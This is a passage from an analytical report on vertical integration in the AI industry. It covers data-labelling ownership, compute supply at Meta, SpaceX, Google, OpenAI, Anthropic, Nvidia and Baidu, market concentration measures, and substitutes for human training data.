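Meta also tried to collect training data from employees' ordinary work. In April 2026 it told staff about the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. Meta wanted to teach AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, how people use things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Its tens of thousands of employees already did these things all day at no extra cost, while an outside vendor would have to pay people to demonstrate them.

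At first Meta's employees could not opt out. They worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the recordings to build systems to replace them. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against it. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. The petition kept growing, and its organisers called for an end to the programme.

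Meta stopped recording its employees' activity because of a security failure. One of its engineers had discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported the halt on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, and Mathur (2026) reported in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that the programme was still suspended two months later. Meta has not ruled out bringing it back as a voluntary programme, and has not said whether it trained any model on the data it had already gathered.

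### Did Meta gain control?

Meta did move closer to supplying its own data, but mainly by putting its own engineers to work, which required no stake in Scale and which any large technology company could try. Its core lab was still buying data from Surge and Mercor in August 2025, and Meta was still a customer of Scale in December 2026. Having its own source of data also did not guarantee that Meta could use it, since it had to stop collecting data from its own employees in the recording programme.

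The deal gave Meta little power over rivals. Meta could have used Scale to delay Google's orders or raise its prices only if Google had remained a customer, and Google began looking for other vendors almost at once. Developers could leave because contracts were flexible and other vendors wanted the work. The deal still disrupted their plans somewhat. Google had to find other vendors for about $200 million of planned work, and developers that wanted a supplier not owned by a competitor had one fewer to choose from. No published evidence shows that this delayed any of their models.

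Bringing the work in-house could matter most by freeing Meta from outside checks, because fewer vendors see the training tasks. But Meta's employees also acted as a check. They signed petitions, talked to reporters and leaked a recording of the chief executive, and one of them found the security failure that stopped the recording programme. Their complaints were mostly about privacy and their own jobs, however, so it is less clear that they would object to what a model was learning. Meta also has more power over employees than over a vendor, and has told many of them to accept data work or leave.

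## Which other AI developers own both compute and data work?

Several other developers own data centres and run some labelling themselves, but none owns every stage. Google comes closest because it designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and has billions of users, but it hires outside firms for much of its human data work. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, owns data centres and employs labellers but buys its chips from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the strongest models while renting most of their compute and buying most of their data.

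In the table, "owned" means the company designs or runs the stage itself. "Part-owned" means it combines its own operation, or a stake in one, with outside suppliers. "Bought in" means other companies do most of the work. Most developers use a mixture, so each label describes the main arrangement.

| Developer | Chips | Data centres | Human data work | Models | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
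| Meta | Mostly bought in | Mostly owned, renting more | Part-owned: Scale stake, own engineers, other vendors | Owned | Owned: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Google | Owned designs | Mostly owned | Bought in: contracted raters and vendors | Owned | Owned: Search, Android, cloud |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Bought in | Owned, partly let to rivals | Part-owned: in-house tutors | Owned | Owned: X, Grok Build |
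| OpenAI | Bought in | Mostly bought in | Mostly bought in | Owned | Part-owned: ChatGPT, other firms' clouds |
| Anthropic | Bought in | Mostly bought in | Mostly bought in | Owned | Part-owned: Claude apps, other firms' clouds |
| Nvidia | Owned designs | Part-owned | Mostly bought in | Owned | Hugging Face purchase pending |
| Baidu | Owned designs | Owned | Part-owned: centres run with local partners | Owned | Owned: search, cloud |

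None of these companies manufactures its own advanced chips, so no row is "owned" all the way across.

### Google

Google has designed its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for more than a decade. It works on them with the chip company Broadcom and hopes to beat Nvidia's hardware with chips built for particular tasks, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. The eighth generation, announced in April 2026, comes in two versions, according to Aivensa's news digest *SpaceX inks partnership with Cursor and reserves a $60B buyout option* (2026). One is for training, where thousands of chips work together for weeks, and the other is for running finished models, where users want quick answers.

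Google offers both compute and data work to its cloud customers, some of which are competitors. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's TPUs. This gives Google some power over a rival's compute, and few other developers have such power.

Yet Google also rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, as do other AI competitors, according to Curry (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. Google probably does so because demand has grown faster than it can build, so owning data centres hasn't made it fully self-sufficient even at the stage where it is strongest.

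Google relies much more on outsiders for human data work. Contractors such as GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employ many of the people who grade and rewrite answers from Google's Gemini models. GlobalLogic cut more than 200 of them in September 2025, and Google responded that they worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Google's parent company.

Google is a large enough customer to have considerable power over these suppliers without owning them, and it can drop them more easily than a vendor it owned. In early 2024 it ended its contract with Appen, an Australian labelling company. Google had been Appen's largest customer, paying it about $83 million the year before, roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Google moved the work elsewhere and continued training models. It also had other vendors to turn to when it decided to leave Scale in 2025.

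### SpaceX and its tenants

After Meta, SpaceX makes the boldest claim to integration. It filed its IPO prospectus in May 2026. PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI* describes the company as a vertically integrated platform, with AI making up nearly all of the market it hopes to serve. Its merger with xAI had already given it the Grok models, the Colossus data centres in Memphis and the social network X. AI Central's newsletter article *Access Revoked* described the merger as putting models, compute, data and distribution under a single owner.

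SpaceX has spent heavily on compute. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts its 2025 spending on AI data centres and chips at $12.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent another $7.7 billion on them, which was about three-quarters of its total capital spending and around two-fifths of Meta's total capital spending that quarter.

Much of this capacity now serves competitors. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for compute that includes all of Colossus 1, the first of the Memphis sites, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. That would total nearly $45 billion over the full term. Reflection AI, a start-up that plans to publish its models' weights, pays $150 million a month for Nvidia chips at Colossus. Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to OODA Loop's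 *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open source AI startup Reflection*.

SpaceX rents compute to its rivals, but it also depends on their payments. Anthropic pays it $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than the $2.5 billion that SpaceX's AI business recently lost in a quarter, although SpaceX also spends money to serve Anthropic.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover its AI building costs in under a month. The estimate uses $2.7 million per megawatt from a draft of the prospectus, a figure that probably leaves out the chips. SpaceX's AI spending in 2025 alone equals about ten months of Anthropic's rent.

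xAI employs its own labellers, called AI tutors, who write, grade and correct answers for Grok. In September 2025 it laid off about 500 general tutors and said it would hire many more specialists in subjects such as science, finance and medicine. The same shift towards experts had hurt Scale, so employing its labellers did not protect xAI from having to replace many of them. xAI was also still a Scale customer when Meta invested in Scale, so having its own workforce did not remove its need for outside vendors.

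### Cursor and the exits from Scale

In 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that its rivals also relied on, much as Meta had done with Scale. Cursor makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. A partnership formed in April gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX exercised the option in June and completed the all-share purchase on 14 August.

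The purchase of Cursor brought SpaceX customers and, potentially, training data. AI Central reports that Cursor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to about $4 billion in a year. Depending on programmers' privacy settings, a coding tool can record which suggestions they keep and which they reject. This information resembles the preference rankings that developers buy from vendors, but it comes from people doing their normal work. Cursor was helping to build SpaceX's models before the purchase closed. In July it released Grok 4.5, which it developed with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

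On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which lets one side cancel within a limited time if the other gets a new owner. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited two earlier breaches. Twitter, now X, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI also refused to give Cursor any future models, including its most advanced one, Astra.

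The threatened cutoff would have had a limited effect on Cursor. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of the tool's traffic. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also noted that programmers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that added OpenAI's newest models, including Astra. SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build two days earlier. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report, says the deal includes stronger protections over how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

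The Cursor and Scale cases are similar. In both, a developer bought a company that had done business with its rivals, and within weeks one of those rivals began to leave because it no longer trusted the owner. But Google was Scale's customer and took its orders elsewhere, while OpenAI was Cursor's supplier and threatened to withhold its product. At Cursor, an independent developer put pressure on the integrated one.

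The rivals also feared losing different things, which may explain why one dispute ended in a new contract. Google was sending Scale work that revealed its plans, and a contract can't make a competitor forget what it has learned. OpenAI's models were already on sale, so its main worry was what SpaceX might do with their answers. A contract can forbid distillation, and OpenAI can watch for unusual use.

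Money may have mattered as much as trust. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French news article, reports TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. Neither company has confirmed this. They also haven't published the new protections, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement would prevent another dispute.

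Rivals don't always respond to a purchase in the same way. AI Central reports that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025 because of reports that OpenAI might buy it. But when SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic promised more compute for its Claude models there. Claude accounted for a large share of Cursor's use, and Anthropic was renting Colossus from SpaceX, so a cutoff would have cost Anthropic sales and strained its relationship with a major supplier.

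### OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute

OpenAI has long depended on Microsoft, its largest early investor, for data centres. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies renegotiated in 2026. According to *China shuts down Manus acquisition*, a round-up of AI news, OpenAI can now sell its models through Amazon Web Services and other clouds. That makes it less dependent on Microsoft for distribution.

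OpenAI had also planned to build its own data centres under the name Stargate. By early 2026 it had reportedly paused this in favour of partnerships, with 4.5 gigawatts planned with Oracle and a 1-gigawatt site in Texas with the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI would still control the design of the computing clusters. This account comes from Particle News' *OpenAI recasts data center strategy as Pentagon clears xAI's Grok*, a second-hand summary of reporting by The Information. Its figures help explain the change, since OpenAI aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030 but had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025. It could not pay for that much construction from its own sales, while a partner can borrow to build and recover the cost through rent.

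Anthropic gets its compute from more suppliers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of it by early 2025. Google's stake carried no votes, like Meta's in Scale. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and the SpaceX contract added another supplier. Losing one of these suppliers would hurt Anthropic, but the others could take over some of the work.

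Some of the money moves in a loop, since Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing time, and SpaceX buys chips from Nvidia. Cen and colleagues warn that such loops can inflate market value, but they can also be a sign of a healthy industry. A simple test is whether customers would buy the compute without the investment. Anthropic, Google and Reflection are all paying for space at Colossus, which suggests the demand there is real, though Nvidia's money may let Anthropic rent more than it otherwise could.

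Both companies buy data from several vendors and also use their own staff and user feedback. Relying on vendors makes their work less secret, but they can switch vendors without writing off an investment, as OpenAI did when it left Scale.

Dependence on partners also affects how freely each developer can act. A company that rents compute to a developer can raise prices, limit capacity or decline to renew, and a cloud company that also invests in the developer has a direct interest in how the developer behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have more outsiders who could refuse them than Google does. But those outsiders are mostly competitors or investors, and their commercial interests may have little to do with safety.

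### Nvidia moves towards models and data

Unlike the other companies, Nvidia started with chips, which it already supplied to most developers before it added models and data. If regulators agree, it will also add a platform for publishing both.

In March 2025 Nvidia bought Gretel, a start-up whose software produces synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real data without copying individual records. Synthetic data can replace some human-made material, especially where the originals are private. Gretel does not give Nvidia a workforce of doctors or programmers, so it is a much weaker route into labelling than Meta's stake in Scale.

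Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would be far larger. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share AI models and datasets, which has more than three million models and 18 million registered users. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion to keep its employees. The deal had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to close it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval. According to Reuters' sources, the US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia take control of a basic distribution point for AI.

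Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had resisted this kind of dependence. A year earlier he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, and he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly 2026, *It's Official*). Nvidia has promised that the site will remain open to every model builder and that users will not need Nvidia chips.

Nvidia would still have some influence if it kept that promise. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. It suggests that other chipmakers, which use the site to test and tune models for their chips, may become less willing to rely on it. Nvidia is also the site's biggest contributor, with more than 500 models and about half as many datasets, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms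 $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it would have the most leverage over small developers and researchers who publish their models openly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through their own services and the large clouds, so Hugging Face would add little to the leverage Nvidia already has over these three companies through its chips.

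### Baidu and China's labelling centres

Like Google, the Chinese search company Baidu designs AI chips (Kunlun), runs a cloud service, trains its own models (Ernie) and distributes them through its search engine. It has gone further than Google in organising human data work, by setting up labelling centres with local governments, including one in Haikou, Hainan. American export controls limit its access to the best foreign chips and to the factories that make them, so owning chip designs helps Baidu less than it helps Google.

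The Chinese state also supports labelling directly. In 2024 the National Data Administration, the government body responsible for data policy, selected seven cities to host labelling bases: Haikou, Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Baoding and Datong. The programme is meant to develop labelling as a local industry that creates jobs and serves many customers. If it works, Chinese developers will have less reason to buy labelling companies, because they can order from the same bases as everyone else. The programme also gives the government more influence over a stage of AI development that American developers have mostly handled through private contracts.

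China can also stop foreign developers from integrating through acquisitions. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, an AI-agent company with strong ties to China. Chinese authorities opened a security review in January 2026. They later blocked the deal, citing technology exports, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions, even though Meta had promised to remove the Chinese owners and close Manus's operations in China.

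### Does owning labelling set the leaders apart?

Owning data labelling does not distinguish the leading AI developers from the others. OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of their labelling and Google contracts out much of its labelling, yet all three are among the strongest developers. Meta and xAI have invested more in owning theirs, and neither has gained a clear lead as a result.

This does not show that ownership is useless. There are only a few frontier developers, and they differ in money, researchers and history as well as in how they get data. Meta also bought its stake because it was behind, so the purchase can look like a cause of weakness when it was a response to it. Comparing Meta before and after the deal would be fairer, but the company also hired new leaders and greatly increased its compute in the same period.

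Cursor offers a more direct comparison, because SpaceX owns the tool, the data centres and a competing model, Grok. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the renamed tool kept models from Anthropic and Google and that Truell was "continuing to double down" on offering a choice. This suggests that integration alone is not enough for SpaceX to move programmers to Grok and drop the other developers. SpaceX had paid $60 billion for a product whose users already liked other companies' models, and removing those models would have reduced the product's value. SpaceX could still remove them if Grok becomes good enough that most users no longer mind.

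Compute separates developers more clearly than labelling does, though a developer only needs access to enough of it and doesn't have to own the data centres. A developer that can't get tens of thousands of advanced chips can't train a frontier model, whatever data it has. OpenAI and Anthropic have secured theirs through contracts worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which few other companies could sign. Good labelling is also necessary, but a developer with money can order it from several vendors and change its orders a few months later.

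## How hard is each input to replace?

Compute is much harder to replace than data labelling. A few companies control the supply of AI chips, and a large data centre can take years to build and power. By contrast, a labelling vendor can grow from almost nothing to nearly $1 billion in annual sales in about a year. Developers can also replace some of the labelling they buy with software or their own staff, although people still write or check much of the data.

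### How economists measure concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the example that is about 3.3, fewer than the four real firms because the largest contributes so much to the index. US antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms.

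A high score shows that there are few sellers, but not that customers are stuck with them. A firm may have a large share because its product is better, and may lose that share quickly if a competitor improves. The score also depends on where the analyst draws the market's boundaries. To judge how hard an input is to replace, it therefore helps to know how quickly a new supplier could appear and whether buyers could manage without the input.

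### Chips, memory and cloud services

*Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, calculates the index for several stages of the compute supply chain. The figures below are for 2025. The accelerator score uses only the market leader's 86% share, which gives 7,396 when squared. The remaining firms could add at most 196.

| Market | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
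| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | One firm, 86% | About 7,400 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working accelerator. For leading-edge chip manufacturing, the study gives Taiwan's 92% share but no company score. If TSMC held all of that share, the score would be about 8,500, but the share comes from 2021 research and may have changed.

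The 86% accelerator figure depends on what counts as the market. Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own data centres, so a count of chips sold to customers can miss them. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, and that its own chips provide around three-quarters of that share. TPUs would then make up about 19% of the total, leaving Nvidia with at most 81%, but a developer without its own chip design still has little choice of supplier.

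Start-ups have not changed this much. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of which chips research papers mention, found that start-up chips still had very few mentions compared with Nvidia's. The most-cited start-up was Groq, which Nvidia had taken over in December 2025. Citations measure what researchers use, not what developers buy, but a serious rival would probably appear in them early.

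Cloud services score as much more competitive, but the score is a little misleading because it uses revenue from all cloud services to estimate computing capacity, and much of that revenue has nothing to do with training AI. Epoch AI measures ownership of AI chips directly and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so they must rent from these companies or from newer providers such as SpaceX.

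Switching cloud providers also does not free a developer from suppliers further up the supply chain. A developer that moves from Microsoft to Amazon may switch from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's, but ASML's machines print the advanced chips of both Nvidia and Amazon. The cloud score is low because a developer can choose between cloud providers, and the chip scores are high because those providers depend on the same few companies.

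### The labelling market

Most labelling vendors are private companies that publish no accounts. Asplund (2026), in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, gathered revenue estimates for seven of them from the research firm Sacra. The table adds figures for Snorkel AI from Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* and newer valuations for two vendors from NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026).

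| Vendor | Estimated annual revenue | Period | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | Not dated | $29 billion (2025) |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | About $24 billion (Forbes estimate) |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion, of which $950 million from labelling | April 2026 | $3.5 billion (2022) |
| Mercor | $1 billion | Early 2026 | $20 billion (November 2026) |
| Snorkel AI | $350 million | September 2026 | $3.5 billion (2026) |
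| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | $2.2 billion |
| micro1 | $300 million | April 2026 | $500 million (2025) |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | $2 billion |

Treating Asplund's seven vendors as the whole market gives an index of about 2,000, a little above the American threshold. This estimate is very rough because the figures come from different years, and Scale's figure includes software sales and is well above the $1 billion or so that Forbes projected for 2026.

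Leaving out other vendors makes the market look more concentrated than it is. Ali Ansari, micro1's chief executive, put the whole market at $10–15 billion in TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. If the market was worth $10 billion, the index for the same seven vendors would be below 600.

Mercor claims its annualised sales reached $3 billion in November 2026, three times Asplund's figure. The index rises to about 2,300 with the latest figure for each vendor in the table, partly because Mercor's is newer than the others. Labelling's score could therefore be above or below the 1,800 threshold, but even the highest estimate is less than a third of the accelerator score.

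Labelling customers are concentrated too. According to Asplund, eight AI developers and large cloud companies dominate spending on labelling, and Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes most of Surge's growth to about a dozen developers. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that about 91% of Mercor's $614 million in sales for the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Losing one large customer can hurt a vendor badly, and that customer can usually find another vendor.

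Meta's core lab was buying Mercor's data in the summer of 2025, but Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely after Mercor suffered a security breach in March 2026. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reported that Mercor's annualised sales nevertheless doubled, from $1 billion to $2 billion, in about four months. Mercor replaced the lost business, and nothing public suggests that Meta's training stopped.

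Asplund goes too far in calling labelling a commodity service with low switching costs, since Meta's researchers reportedly thought Surge and Mercor did better work than Scale. But Asplund also points out that contractors can switch vendors as easily as customers can. A company that buys a labelling vendor gets its software, managers and contracts, but the doctors and programmers who do the work can sign up with a competitor.

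### Starting a vendor or building a data centre

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment company that matched programmers in India with American employers. By its own account, it took 27 months to grow from $1 million in annualised sales to $3 billion. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020, and it grew to $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024 without outside funding, according to *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025).

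Older companies have entered the market even faster. Handshake spent more than a decade as a job site for students and graduates before it began selling AI training work. The Information reported that this business grew in one year from between $5 million and $10 million in annualised sales to nearly $1 billion. Snorkel, a data-software company founded in 2019, launched a service selling finished datasets in September 2025. A year later its annualised revenue had grown from about $20 million to more than $350 million.

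These companies could grow quickly because a vendor needs little equipment. It recruits contractors online, checks their work and pays them from what its customers pay. Mercor has about 400 full-time employees and says it has been profitable since it launched. Handshake could also draw on a network of 18 million students and graduates, which a complete newcomer would have to build. Entry is harder than these successes suggest, because failed vendors attract little attention, but enough have succeeded to show that a new supplier can reach a useful size within a year or two.

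Investors seem willing to fund even very small vendors. A Chinese company reached a $1 billion valuation on only $30 million in orders, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

A gigawatt data centre takes much more money and time to build than a data-labelling company. Meta's agreement to finance and develop its Hyperion site, which will eventually be larger than a gigawatt, is worth $27 billion. Mercor, a data-labelling company, raised a total of $1.1 billion in its last two funding rounds, about 4% of that.

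Electricity can take longer to obtain than the building. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. A developer can shorten the wait by finding a site with spare power or generating its own. It must then get chips from the few suppliers described above, who may already have promised their output to others.

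A new developer can rent compute instead of building a data centre, as Reflection AI does at Colossus for $150 million a month. That is $1.8 billion a year, about five times Mercor's total sales in 2025. Reflection is also a Mercor customer, so even a young developer can buy from the same vendor as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can't easily get as much compute as they have.

### What do developers spend on each?

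Developers appear to spend far more on compute than on human data, but estimates of the gap differ widely. Epoch AI puts global capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Ansari's estimate of $10–15 billion for the human data market is 1–1.5% of that. The latest figures for the eight vendors in the table add up to about $7.6 billion, or less than 1%.

The gap at Meta looks similar. Meta reportedly agreed to pay Scale at least $450 million a year, and the engineers it moved into data work might cost another $1.6 billion a year on the assumptions used earlier. Together, these amounts are about 1.5% of the $135–145 billion Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. The true share could be higher, because Meta also buys from other vendors and some of its capital spending is unrelated to AI.

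Ansari expects the market for human data to reach nearly $100 billion by about the end of 2027. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a TechCrunch article about micro1, some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on compute. Ansari's forecast helps him pitch his company to investors, but vendors' forecasts have not always been too high. In mid-2026 Mercor told investors that its annualised sales would reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year, and in November it claimed they had reached $3 billion.

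The estimates disagree partly because they count different kinds of compute. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and developers use much of their own share to answer customers' questions. Suppose a quarter of the $1 trillion went to frontier developers and they used a tenth of that for training. Training compute would then cost $25 billion, and $10–15 billion of human data would be 40–60% as much. The quarter and the tenth are invented, but they show that data can be about 1% of the AI industry's total spending and still a large part of the cost of training a model.

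The larger an input's share of a developer's costs, the more a rise in its price matters. *Artificial Intelligence* uses the standard economic result that if an input makes up a share *s* of total cost, a small price rise of *p* per cent raises total cost by about *s* × *p* per cent. If data accounts for 5% of a developer's costs and compute for 60%, a 10% rise in the price of data adds about 0.5% to total cost, while the same rise in the price of compute adds about 6%. Data vendors could therefore raise their prices substantially without changing what a developer can afford to build.

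A cheap input can still stop production if nobody else sells it. The study's example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. China produces about 99% of the world's supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China then rose sharply. Human data is also a small part of total spending, but many companies in several countries sell it, and new ones keep appearing.

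### What could replace outside labelling?

AI feedback lets developers do much more with a small amount of human work. Reuters reported in 2025 that one expert annotation could cost up to $100. At that price, having people grade 64 attempts at a single task would cost $6,400. An expert could instead write a checklist once, and a model could use it to grade those attempts and any later ones.

The evidence that AI feedback works is good but incomplete. In Surge's sudo L7 benchmark, model graders agreed with an engineer about as often as a second engineer did, but they still disagreed on roughly 15% of verdicts. Training on thousands of attempts would average out most of those disagreements if they were random, but if the graders consistently favoured, say, longer answers, training would push the model towards longer answers.

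The people who write the criteria are harder to replace. Senior engineers wrote Surge's criteria. Rubricon's software wrote its own rubrics, but the test compared them with rubrics from another automated method, so it does not show that automated rubrics train a model as well as human-written ones.

Synthetic data is useful where current models already do the work well. micro1 now generates video descriptions automatically. The company can sell some datasets to several customers and keep 80–90% of the price, compared with the 30–40% that vendors typically keep on work by paid experts. But a model that writes training examples mostly passes on what it already knows. To teach another model something new, it needs an outside source of correction, such as a person, an experiment or a program that checks the answer.

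Automatically checked tasks provide that correction, so they are probably the strongest substitute for human data. A program can check millions of times whether a calculation is right or whether software passes its tests. The model also finds its own solutions instead of copying a person's, so it can become better than the available examples. Rufus-Air's public tasks show that a developer can get started without buying from a vendor.

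Even so, developers still pay people for coding data, which should be the easiest kind to automate. Reuters reports that coding is one of Snorkel's biggest areas of demand, and Meta moved thousands of engineers into writing coding tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that automatic tests can reject good solutions and reward bad ones. Someone therefore has to design and check the tests. Public projects also supply fewer of the long, messy problems that professional engineers face. Data is even harder to automate in fields without a clear right answer, such as legal advice or talking to a patient, because no program can tell whether the work was good.

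A developer can replace a labelling vendor with in-house experts, but it still has to employ people with the right expertise. This suits software and AI research, where developers already have many specialists on staff. For other fields, a developer would have to recruit doctors, tax lawyers and chemists, whom it might need for only a few weeks. A vendor can spread the cost of finding them across many customers.

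Sales at the labelling vendors Mercor, Handshake and Snorkel grew severalfold while AI feedback and automatic checking were improving, which suggests that these substitutes have not yet reduced total demand for human work. This evidence is indirect, because developers' budgets were also growing quickly and demand might have risen even faster without the substitutes.

Vendors are also selling the substitutes. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds practice environments, in July 2026. Snorkel's specialists write tasks and grading rubrics while models do much of the quality checking. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that he expects all useful training data to need both automation and some human input for the foreseeable future. He sells both, so he has an interest in this view, but it fits what developers are buying.

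### Does better AI make compute matter more?

Better AI probably makes developers depend even more on compute relative to human labelling, because most substitutes for human labelling use more compute. A model judge uses compute every time it grades an answer, and reinforcement learning may require dozens of attempts at each task. A developer that automates labelling replaces an input it can buy from many vendors with one that depends on a few chip suppliers.

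Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Assuming its 400 employees earn an average of $250,000, that is about $300 million a year. Mercor still spends much more on contractors, at over $4 million a day, or more than $1.4 billion a year.

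Mercor also expects to pay people a smaller share of its revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, reports that Mercor kept 33% of its sales after direct costs, mainly contractors' pay, in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts 56% by 2030. Automation would explain some of that rise, and selling the same data to several customers would explain more. The forecast went to potential investors, so it may be optimistic.

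Foody argues that better models increase the demand for human knowledge, and that may well be true too. Once a model can do routine programming, its developer starts training it on harder engineering or on medicine, and needs new experts. Spending on human data could then keep growing even if each new skill takes fewer hours of human work. But total spending doesn't determine which input is harder to replace. A developer that loses a data vendor can usually order similar work from another within weeks or months, while one that loses a large share of its compute may not find a supplier with enough to spare.

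People could become harder to replace again if progress came to depend on very rare expertise. In some branches of mathematics or chip design, only a few hundred people may be able to judge a new result. Even then, the labelling vendor would be replaceable, because the experts could work for other vendors or directly for a developer. To keep them from its rivals, a developer would have to hire them or pay them to work for nobody else, and owning a stake in a labelling company would not achieve that.

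## Could an owner of both profit by cutting off its rivals?

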